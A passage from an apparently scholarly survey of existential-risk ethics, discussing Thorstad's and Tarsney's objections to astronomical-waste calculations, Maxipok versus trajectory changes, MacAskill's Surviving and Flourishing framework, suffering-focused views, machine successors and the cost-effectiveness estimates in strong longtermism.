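Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* objects to calculations that ignore these later dangers. Bostrom's 2013 example shows how much they matter. His figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, or about a billion lives per century for ten million centuries. At a constant risk of even 0.1 per cent per century, humanity would have less than one chance in 10⁴³⁰⁰ of lasting that long. An even chance would require a risk of about one in 14 million per century.

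If the risk is 20 per cent per century, lowering this century's risk by one in a hundred million would save an expected 50 lives, instead of Bostrom's 100 million. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per century, it would save an expected 10,000.

A permanent risk also weakens the case for safety over speed, because it acts like a discount rate. A risk of 20 per cent per century is about 0.22 per cent per year. If this risk continues before and after settlement, cutting some additional risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about four and a half years, instead of ten million years.

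Growth can make risk reduction much more valuable, especially the cubic growth Ord suggested for a humanity spreading through space. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Value grows steadily | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
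| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

Even with cubic growth, a permanent risk of 20 per cent keeps the benefit far below the astronomical figures. Thorstad also doubts that such growth would begin soon. Demographers project a shrinking population, and a civilization would have to be very determined to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries.

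Lasting protection would be worth more than protection for one century, but possibly not enormously more. In the constant-value model, cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, would add only five ninths of a century's value. A 90 per cent cut, to 2 per cent, would add 45 centuries' value. To secure a future of millions of years, people would have to bring the risk close to zero and keep it there.

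### The time of perils

Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. He thought the danger might become much smaller if people get through this period.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each, and the risk then falls permanently to *s*. In the model with constant value per century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

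*fv* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first part is never more than *fv*. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous if *s* is small. For a 10 per cent cut in a risk of 20 per cent, Thorstad gets these results, again in centuries of present value.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
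|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Both conditions matter. Suppose you have a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life if you survive it. You should try hard to survive. If you face the same daily risk for a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do today, and you might do better to enjoy the time you have.

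Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would make extinction thousands of times less likely. One sort of progress would be for countries to act together. But China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so if either government went from caring only about its own citizens to caring about everyone, it would care about less than seven times as many people. For the United States, with about 4 per cent, the factor would be about 25. Such changes would help, but the risk would need to fall by a much larger factor.

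Thorstad also disputes Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety to bring risk down. He objects that danger in the 2020 model comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. The later version with Trammell partly addresses this by making risk depend on technology. It doesn't address Thorstad's other objection, that real governments may spend far less on safety than the model's ideal planner. A country that reduces existential risk pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, and politicians rarely gain votes by protecting people who will live in a thousand years.

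Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, because these are very unlikely to strike two planets at about the same time, but natural risks are already very low. Other planets would offer less protection against an engineered disease that travellers could carry, or against a hostile superintelligent machine. Ćirković points out that a civilization spread across many light-years could have years of warning before a catastrophe reached its other settlements. This is a good reason to expect safety in the distant future, but such a civilization will take millennia to build, which is too long if the time of perils has to be short.

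Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. He says the question is too complicated to settle in a paper. This omission is important because some people who expect a time of perils think AI is the most likely way out of it.

These objections show that nobody should be confident that the danger will pass, but someone who maximizes expected value doesn't need to be. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to one in ten million per century after two dangerous centuries, and a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about as much as 1,600 centuries like the present one, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1 per cent chance. To bring the value from that chance below a single century,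 she would have to put the probability of such a time of perils below one in 160,000. Thorstad's arguments don't justify that much confidence, so his result lowers the value of safety but doesn't make it small.

### Effects that fade

Both the simple model and the time-of-perils model take the size of the cut in risk as given. In practice, people have to predict what their actions will achieve. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that no one could sensibly base a choice on forecasts more than a few centuries ahead. Tarsney gives several reasons to agree in a 2020 draft. Expert forecasts about politics and economics are often poor, and forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. Small causes can have large effects in complex systems, and hardly anyone in history has correctly predicted events centuries away.

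The evidence on forecasting is limited, since no one has collected and checked a large set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. Also, some very long-range predictions are easy. If you point a laser at the sky, you can be fairly sure that some of its light will still be travelling in that direction in a billion years, but it is hard to predict effects that matter.

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) compares two ways to spend a million dollars. A health programme in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on dangerous diseases would slightly increase the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and Tarsney counts only the research's benefits after that period.

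Those benefits can end in two ways. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so that the region would have contained a civilization in any case. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. If such events happen at a yearly rate *λ*, the expected value of the research is

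*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) × *e*^(−*λt*) d*t*,

where *p* is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years and *v*(*t*) is the value per year that civilization adds at time *t* after that. The last factor is the chance that the effect of the research has lasted until then.

Tarsney deliberately chose a very low value for *p*. He supposed that if everyone alive spent a thousand years working only on humanity's survival, they would raise its chances by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, which makes *p* equal to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In one version, people start to settle other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people living around each star. In the other, they stay on Earth. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of that of the health programme.

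| Yearly chance that the effect ends | People settle other stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle space, the research is better if the yearly chance is below about one in 7,400, or about 1.3 per cent per century. That is far below the 20 per cent in Thorstad's example. If people stay on Earth, the yearly chance has to be below about one in 83 million, which seems too much to hope for.

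With settlement, the result depends heavily on how long the effects last, because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If the effects last ten times as long, the research can be worth 10,000 times as much. But if the yearly chance of the effects ending is one in 100,000, about 99 per cent of the benefit comes within a million years. Tarsney suggests this could be a reason to plan for thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

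The value of *p* matters just as much, and other estimates are far higher. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that 100 billion dollars could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. If every million dollars contributed equally, each million would reduce the risk by one in ten million, which is five million times Tarsney's figure.

We can put both figures into Thorstad's model with a permanent risk of 20 per cent per century. If people on Earth produce six billion years of healthy life per year, as Tarsney assumes, a century is worth 600 billion such years. Cutting this century's risk by *p* is worth *p* × *v*/*r*. The million dollars then provides 300,000 years of healthy life on Todd's figure, thirty times as much as the health programme, but only about three weeks on Tarsney's. So reducing existential risk could be an excellent use of money even if the danger never ends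 and nobody settles space, but this depends on how much risk the money can remove, and the estimates differ by a factor of millions.

### Back to small probabilities

Tarsney doesn't think we should choose one value for each of these numbers, because we are uncertain about all of them. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance that the yearly risk of the effect ending is no more than one in a million, the research is worth at least 47 health programmes. When he adds a 1 per cent chance that settlers travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and a one-in-a-million chance that they fill space with simulated minds, the figure rises to at least 160 billion.

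The probability that all of these assumptions hold is only one in 10¹⁴, though each looks cautious on its own. Even if they all hold, the research has only a tiny chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the scenario with simulated minds might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considered this overconfident, which seems right, but no observation could show whether the correct figure is one in a million or one in a trillion.

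Tarsney proposes measuring how much a choice depends on remote possibilities by removing the best and worst outcomes until the preferred option changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to favour the health programme. On more optimistic ones, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. He concludes that the case for the long term is robust for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but that it may depend on fanaticism. People who disagree about how much safety a million dollars can buy will therefore disagree about whether spending the money that way is a Pascalian gamble.

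### Whether anyone can tell what helps

Tarsney's model assumes that the research makes survival more likely. Philosophers including James Lenman and Hilary Greaves have discussed a deeper worry, which they call cluelessness, that we may have no idea whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run.

Some ignorance of this kind is harmless. If you stop to let a car pass, you slightly change the traffic, which may eventually change who meets whom and who is born. Someone born as a result might become a tyrant. But you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you stop than if you don't, so it seems reasonable to treat these possibilities as cancelling out. Greaves thinks the hard cases are those where we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

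Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could save humanity from an asteroid on course for Earth, but it could also allow someone to direct a harmless one towards Earth. Ord thinks that developing it now would be a mistake for this reason. Suppose a donor can say only that funding it would change extinction risk by between minus two and plus one in a billion, and has no reason to prefer any number in that range. She can't calculate a single expected value. Knowing that the future contains 10³⁵ lives doesn't help her, because it multiplies the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same factor.

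Cluelessness is also a problem for people who would rather fund healthcare. Saving a child's life affects population, economic growth and politics for centuries, and these effects might be much larger than the benefit to the child. If a donor chooses to ignore effects she can't predict, she has a good reason to prefer healthcare. But if she wants to maximize expected value over the whole future, switching to a cause with visible results doesn't remove the uncertainty.

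The best reply in favor of reducing existential risk is that extinction is unusually lasting. The next government may reverse a reform achieved today, or the reform might have happened anyway a few decades later. Humanity can't recover from extinction, however, and Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that a replacement civilization would appear at a rate of no more than one per million years. If that is right, the emergence of another civilization would not soon cancel the effect of preventing extinction.

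The permanence of extinction is a strong reply to the claim that all our effects fade quickly. But preventing one catastrophe may not secure a lasting future, since humanity could still die out in the next. And knowing that extinction is permanent doesn't tell us how to prevent it. Stockpiling food could help survivors of an asteroid impact, and it is hard to see how it would make extinction more likely. But it would do little against many of the dangers that worry people most, and the effects of technologies that might do more are often the hardest to predict.

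## Whether survival is the right thing to maximize

Extinction matters so much to a total utilitarian partly because it can't be undone. But a few other things might last as long, such as a constitution that no later generation can change, or a permanent division of the galaxies. If people can influence those as well, Bostrom's instruction to minimize existential risk is incomplete.

### The step to Maxipok

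Bostrom told the utilitarian to concentrate on *p*, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because starting earlier hardly changes *V*, the value of what follows. Maxipok generalizes this advice into a rule to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without such a catastrophe. Because the rule makes no distinction among OK outcomes, it depends on the premise that people today can do little to change *V* by any other means. An argument about timing can't establish that premise.

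*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, separates the two ways of doing good. Suppose an act changes *p* to *p′* and *V* to *V′*. Compared with wasting the same time or money, it gains

(*p′* − *p*) × *V* + *p′* × (*V′* − *V*).

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, which Maxipok leaves out, is the gain from a better future if no catastrophe happens.

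Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity avoids catastrophe, and the chance of that is already 99 per cent. Making survival certain adds 0.01 × 100, or 1. Making the whole future 1 per cent better adds 0.99 × 1, or almost as much. As in Ord's formulas for lasting improvements and risk reduction, both gains are a share of the value of the entire future, so a longer future raises both by the same proportion. If the chance of survival were 50 per cent, raising it by one percentage point would still add 1, but making the future 1 per cent better would add only 0.5.

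Following Maxipok could even do harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists could use new bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and make all later civilization 5 per cent less valuable. On the scale above, creating this government gains 1 and loses 5, yet anyone following Maxipok would create it.

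### Beckstead's adjustment

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had raised the underlying objection more than a decade earlier, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He pointed out that curing a child's blindness helps the child and may also speed up economic development a little. Bostrom had plausible arguments that benefits like these matter less than reducing existential risk. But some acts also cause a trajectory change, which is a lasting change in how good the future is at each time. Preventing extinction is the most extreme example, and Bostrom had not compared reducing existential risk with trajectory changes in general.

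Beckstead therefore restated the argument and changed its second half.

| Step | Bostrom's argument as Beckstead summarizes it | Beckstead's revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Humanity's future influence, and so the future's value, is astronomically large in expectation, so its long-term potential matters most | The same |
| 4 | Some acts have a non-negligible effect on existential risk | Some acts have a non-negligible effect on the world's trajectory |
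| 5 | If steps 3 and 4 are true, the best act depends mainly on effects on existential risk | If steps 3 and 4 are true, the best act depends mainly on effects on the trajectory |
| 6 | So people should judge acts mainly by their effect on existential risk | So people should judge acts mainly by their effect on the trajectory |

He agreed that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms enough to make the future a millionth better. But the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where to work, because it leaves out how many people already work on the problem and how much difference one more person would make.

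The revision makes broad efforts more attractive. People can reasonably list the largest specific risks and look for ways to reduce them, but nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. Beckstead inferred that people who want to create smaller trajectory changes should rely less on detailed forecasts and more on things like better education, science and political systems. He didn't think this settled the matter, because claims about how ordinary good works affect the distant future are also very speculative.

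Bostrom replied by email that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to only "do what is best" and is useless. He added that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, because getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe. He also denied that Maxipok favours direct methods such as asteroid defence over indirect ones.

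Beckstead's objection changes what a total utilitarian should do with the time she gains by waiting, but it doesn't strengthen the case for speed. In a billion-year future, a lasting 1 per cent improvement is worth about ten million years of delay, about as much as a one-percentage-point cut in risk.

### Improvements that last

A defender of Maxipok can reply that very few improvements are like the one in the example, which has to last as long as humanity does and be contingent, meaning it wouldn't have come about anyway. If a 1 per cent improvement lasts only a million years of a billion-year future, it is worth about as much as cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. If there was also a 90 per cent chance that someone else would soon have made the same improvement, it is worth a tenth of that.

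Most progress fails one of these tests. Beckstead observed that someone else would have invented the light bulb if Thomas Edison hadn't. The United States Constitution could easily have been different, and it is hard to change, but it has lasted less than 250 years. Later generations can also usually fix the problems they inherit. Beckstead made exceptions for cases where their values have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or where a bad standard has become too expensive to replace.

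*Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that such exceptions will become far more common, because events this century could permanently fix some features of the future. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since software can make exact copies of itself, keep backups and check its present goals against the originals. Star systems may also be so easy to defend that whoever settles one first keeps it. According to the paper, some permanent "lock-in" of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

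Such a lock-in might not be permanent. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, replied that an AI with fixed goals would still gather new evidence, which might change how it pursued those goals or even what it understood them to mean. But if extinction alone had permanent effects, that would justify only a narrower rule than Maxipok: keeping some civilization of human origin going, even one made up entirely of machines that had killed their makers.

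People may also be unable to tell in advance whether a permanent effect will be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes this objection with the example of immortality. People who never died might entrench their mistakes forever, or they might have time to learn from them. A space treaty written today might likewise stop wiser people from writing a better one later. This is the problem of cluelessness again, and it is worse here than for extinction, because people trying to prevent extinction at least know which outcome they want to avoid.

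### Whether futures are all or nothing

Maxipok would also be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. Once humanity had avoided the worthless ones, little would be left to improve. Bostrom relied on this idea in his reply to Beckstead, suggesting that many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the idea Dichotomy and examines three reasons for believing it.

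Bostrom's own reason was that people might converge on doing good. People with enormous wealth might run out of selfish uses for it, and then even a weak wish to do good would decide how they spent the rest. But they could be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist. An immortal dictator might also avoid moral arguments because they could change his mind.

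Dichotomy might also be true if value levels off early. If a hundred billion people living wonderfully happy and free lives on an unspoiled Earth would already be close to the best possible future, then almost any decent future would be too. But the limit has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it, and high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. Even then, futures full of suffering could vary enormously in how bad they were.

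The third possibility is that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than any other likely use, so every future that misses it is comparatively worthless. Some people's experiences suggest that value varies this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But few people would trade ten years as good as their best moments for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best experience possible. The paper does not settle the question, but argues that different groups may divide up space and that some could use their share well while others wasted theirs, so the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible. A reader replied that with thousands of groups, the differences would average out, and the total would be hard to influence except by surviving until the division.

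Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, and "at best" that in Bostrom's own words, so a counterexample such as the world government doesn't refute it. The paper tests a much stronger claim, that in the most important decisions any act that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt would want to see a rule that works better in practice before giving up Maxipok. He also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy plausible, on which most things that could permanently move humanity away from the best futures would cost it more than 90 per cent of the possible value, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes.

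Maxipok also has a practical advantage. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last forever.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill has quantified the alternative in a series of essays for Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) distinguishes Surviving, the chance of avoiding a roughly worthless future this century, from Flourishing, the value of the future if humanity does avoid one. MacAskill measures Flourishing as a share of the best feasible future, which he defines as one better than 99.99 per cent of those he thinks possible.

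MacAskill thinks Surviving is above 80 per cent and Flourishing below 10 per cent. At exactly those figures, ending all risk to survival adds 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. With Surviving at 99 per cent and Flourishing at 1 per cent, it would add 9,801 times as much as ending all risk to survival.

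The low figure for Flourishing comes from the two essays with Moorhouse. They argue that the best futures are a narrow target and that society probably won't steer towards it. A future society could seem like paradise to people today and still be badly wrong about an important moral question.

By the same arithmetic, Flourishing offers more room for improvement whenever it is the lower of the two percentages. Seth Herd raised an objection in a comment on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the essays. Herd thinks people who study advanced AI closely can't reasonably put the risk of disaster below 10 per cent, so survival is far from assured. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails if the risk is very high. But if Flourishing is 10 per cent, the risk has to exceed 90 per cent before Surviving offers more room for improvement. At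 a 50 per cent risk, Flourishing still offers nine times as much room as Surviving.

However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to what a given effort can achieve. In a footnote to the collected *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill (2025) calculates that one extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. But going from 10 to 11 per cent makes the entire future a tenth better, which is a huge achievement. A 1 per cent improvement like the one in the earlier example would raise Flourishing only from 10 to 10.1 per cent, and would be worth slightly less than one point of Surviving. The eightfold advantage therefore favours work on Flourishing only if a point of Flourishing is less than eight times as hard to gain as a point of Surviving. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving Flourishing as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only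 that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

He also argues that Flourishing is more neglected, because nearly everyone wants to avoid dying soon, while few people worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. Existential risk would be high only if people failed badly at pursuing their own interests. Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal whenever foresight is needed, and pointed out that people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing. Both could be right, because people may want to survive much more than they want a morally excellent future and still do too little about either.

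MacAskill also argues that a world that only just escapes catastrophe is probably badly run, so its future is worth less than average. A commenter, Larks, objected that competition between companies and countries makes advanced AI more dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, so a world under a single ruler might be safer but worse. MacAskill replied that the past benefits of competition may not continue in a future where science has little left to discover, but said he felt torn.

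Part of this dispute is about what "existential catastrophe" means. Bostrom also counts "shrieks", in which an advanced civilization realizes only a small part of what was possible, as existential catastrophes. If a future that realizes only 10 per cent of its potential counts as one, then MacAskill's work on Flourishing is already work on existential risk, and Maxipok recommends it. The rule then no longer singles out survival, and anyone using it has to decide how much value humanity can lose before an outcome stops being "OK".

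### Whether the future would be good

So far, everyone in this dispute has assumed that surviving is better than not surviving. Bostrom's third premise is that people in a spacefaring civilization would have lives worth living. If the future would be bad on balance, *V* is negative and both of his conclusions reverse, so raising *p* makes things worse and each year of delay is a gain.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in detail that reducing the risk of extinction does more good than harm in expectation. They expect humanity's descendants to have roughly the values that people today would hold after careful thought, and the technology to act on them. Factory farming will probably end or become more humane as people extend their concern to animals, and surveys suggest that people have been getting happier. For people who care mainly about suffering, they add that humanity might relieve suffering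 elsewhere in the universe, and that if it died out, worse settlers might take humanity's place. Work against extinction also tends to reduce other catastrophic risks and encourage countries to cooperate.

The weakest part of this case is the extrapolation from moral progress. Someone in 1921 who expected human kindness to keep growing and so reduce the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises the same worry about digital minds, which people might treat mainly as tools. Digital minds matter far more here than animals do, because animals need a planet, while machines could use nearly all of the Sun's energy output, which MacAskill notes is two billion times what reaches the Earth.

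S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, they would have to be very likely to make survival bad. If the terrible futures are as bad as the good ones are good, their probability must exceed one half. If they are ten times as bad, the threshold falls to one in eleven. In a draft estimate, MacAskill gave suffering between four and ten times the weight of happiness. He still suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, because he expects suffering to be less common than missed opportunities for happiness and because s-risks are hard to reduce.

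Suffering-focused views go further. On the mildest, suffering counts for more than happiness. On the strictest, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. People who hold the strictest view need not accept the procreation asymmetry, because they can agree that happy lives are good while denying that those lives compensate for agony. They appeal to what philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion, which involves two possible worlds. In the first, everyone is extremely happy. The second contains a larger number of people in torment, plus an enormous number whose lives are barely worth living. A total utilitarian has to prefer the second world if the barely good lives are numerous enough. Giving suffering a hundred times the weight doesn't help, because a hundred times as many barely good lives would restore the result.

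On the strictest view, settling space is harmful if it causes extreme suffering for even a small share of beings, however happy the rest are. Since the number of victims grows with the number of settled stars, the large figures behind the astronomical waste argument make settlement look worse. The main exception, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention, is if humanity prevents more suffering than it causes. Most people with such views still don't favour extinction in practice. Trying to cause it would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and make cooperation with everyone else impossible, and it could lead to other catastrophes. They have much better reason to work on making a surviving civilization less cruel.

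Even someone with no special concern for suffering can conclude that survival is bad in expectation. Suppose that happy lives add less and less value as their number grows, as many people think, but that every additional life of torment is as bad as the last. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10²². If one solar system of happy people already comes close to the limit on goodness, a one in 10²² chance that someone fills all the others with misery is enough to make survival bad in expectation. One reader thought such futures very unlikely unless someone created suffering deliberately as a threat, because people who prefer death to life could end their lives. But that wouldn't make the probability anywhere near as low as one in 10²², so the better response is to doubt a theory on which so remote a possibility determines whether survival is good.

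The *Better Futures* essays mostly leave terrible futures aside. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill did this to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely. In an EA Forum *Discussion Thread* (2025), zdgroff judged the value of a surviving civilization to be positive, "but not robustly so". He thought that spreading happiness to the stars is probably little harder than just spreading there, but that humanity's record is ambiguous. He also thought that improving the future, if possible, is more reliably good than prolonging it, which people who expect a bad future and people who expect a merely mediocre one can both accept.

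### Who has to survive

Neither total utilitarianism nor Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires the survivors to be human. If machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxies with flourishing minds, a total utilitarian would regret the harm to the people they replaced but wouldn't call the universe wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it.

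For a total utilitarian, a civilization of machines without experiences would be as bad as an empty universe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilization with astonishing technology in which nobody is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". The loss would be almost as great even if the machines let some humans survive, as people have preserved giant pandas.

It may be very hard to tell these two futures apart in advance. Someone who thinks the machines are equally likely to flourish or to feel nothing should count the change as losing half the value of the future. That is fifty times as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in existential risk, so even a utilitarian with no loyalty to her own species has a strong reason not to hand the universe over to the machines until she knows more.

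If the machines would certainly flourish, her view conflicts with what most people want. The economist Tyler Cowen once put a similar case to the philosopher Peter Singer, in which aliens come to take Earth and would be happier there than humans are. Cowen said he didn't know any utilitarian who would side with the aliens, and Singer replied that he would. A commenter on MacAskill's launch post found this chilling and said that Singer was supporting genocide in theory.

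Bostrom discussed the same conflict in *Superintelligence*. If pleasure is all that matters, a morally perfect superintelligence might turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure. He suggested letting it have almost all of the accessible universe except the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the reserve would take up about one part in 20 billion of the total. A total utilitarian would lose as much through a two-month delay, according to the earlier figures for receding galaxies and wasted starlight.

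Bostrom was inclined to prefer this arrangement even if morality strictly required giving up everything. A pure total utilitarian can't agree, since one galaxy of extra pleasure is still an enormous amount. But anyone who gives even a little weight to human survival can secure it by giving up only a tiny share of the universe. The reserve might also be good in its own right. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, MacAskill is troubled that total utilitarianism implies we should fill the future with copies of whichever digital mind scores best. He has proposed "saturationism", the view that further lives stop adding value once there are enough similar ones. On that view, a galaxy of humans would add value that another galaxy of identical minds could not.

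The compromise works only while someone can still decide who gets which galaxies. If the only options were humans confined to Earth or flourishing machines everywhere, a total utilitarian would value the machines' future up to 10⁴² times as much and would have to choose it, while the people alive at the time would have strong reason to stop her.

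## How the argument shaped longtermist priorities

Later writers kept Bostrom's conclusion that safety comes first and made little use of his conclusion that delay is an enormous loss. They also tried to make the case for safety without relying on total utilitarianism, which most donors and voters don't accept. The most ambitious result was strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about our most important decisions is their effect on the far future.

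### What later writers kept

Bostrom himself began to shift the emphasis away from delay. The subtitle of *Astronomical Waste* (2003) was about delay, but he didn't mention it in the abstract of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In the 2013 paper, he cited *Astronomical Waste* for its count of possible lives and for the point that even a small chance of existential catastrophe can matter a great deal.

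Bostrom also replaced his earlier classes of existential catastrophe, which he had called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, with four new ones: humanity goes extinct, stagnates permanently, reaches advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects. A civilization that develops a few centuries late falls into none of these classes.

The 2013 paper added an argument about mistakes in risk estimates. Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the world. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is badly wrong, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster if it is, the risk is about one in 100,000. Bostrom concluded that nobody should treat a risk as negligible just because it is hard to quantify. This reasoning made new technologies a higher priority than asteroids or volcanoes,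 which humanity has a long record of surviving.

Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), kept the claim that the future's expected value is vast, but broadened the focus from existential risk alone to include other lasting changes in humanity's trajectory. He also wanted the argument to rely on fewer moral assumptions. In the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, he addressed the objection that the case for the far future assumes that the value of extra people grows in proportion to their number. He replied that humanity could lose most of its potential, or change course for the better, without any change in population size.

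Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) kept Bostrom's concern with humanity's potential but didn't base it on a sum of happy lives. Someone who sees little value in creating extra people might still feel part of a chain of 10,000 generations and not want to belong to the one that breaks it. Ord also estimated the risk from particular dangers over the next century: 10 per cent for AI, about 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war. He wrote that the world spends less than a thousandth of a per cent of its income on such risks, and suggested spending at least a hundred times as much, and perhaps 1 per cent eventually. Bostrom's arithmetic would justify far larger sacrifices.

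In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill gave the argument its most rigorous form. They credit Bostrom with conclusion B, that total utilitarians should maximize the chance that humanity ultimately settles space, but leave out his conclusion A. They even suggest that a society unsure how to help the far future could invest its money and spend it generations later, when people might know more.

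### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill claim that, in decisions such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They also claim that such an option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They count everything after roughly the next hundred years as the far future.

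"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses malaria bednets as its benchmark for roughly the most good that money can do in the near future. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For strong longtermism to hold, at least one option must do far more good than this for the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill respond to the worry that the effects of our actions fade by pointing to "persistent states", which the world would stay in for a very long time, such as extinction or permanent rule by an AI with fixed goals. If people can change the chance that the world enters a better state instead of a worse one, the effect lasts as long as the state does.

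They then estimate how many people, or other beings of similar moral status, are still to come. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider cautious because even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would add 10³² to the expected number. For sceptics they also use 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. For the smallest number, they assume that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century and no digital minds.

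Their estimate for AI runs as follows:

- There is at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction.
- A billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, which cuts the risk by one in 100,000.
- Each $100 is a ten-millionth of that money, so it cuts the risk by one in a trillion.
- With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, $100 is worth 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as the same money spent on bednets.

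They made similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics. The table gives the expected number of lives for each $100.

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

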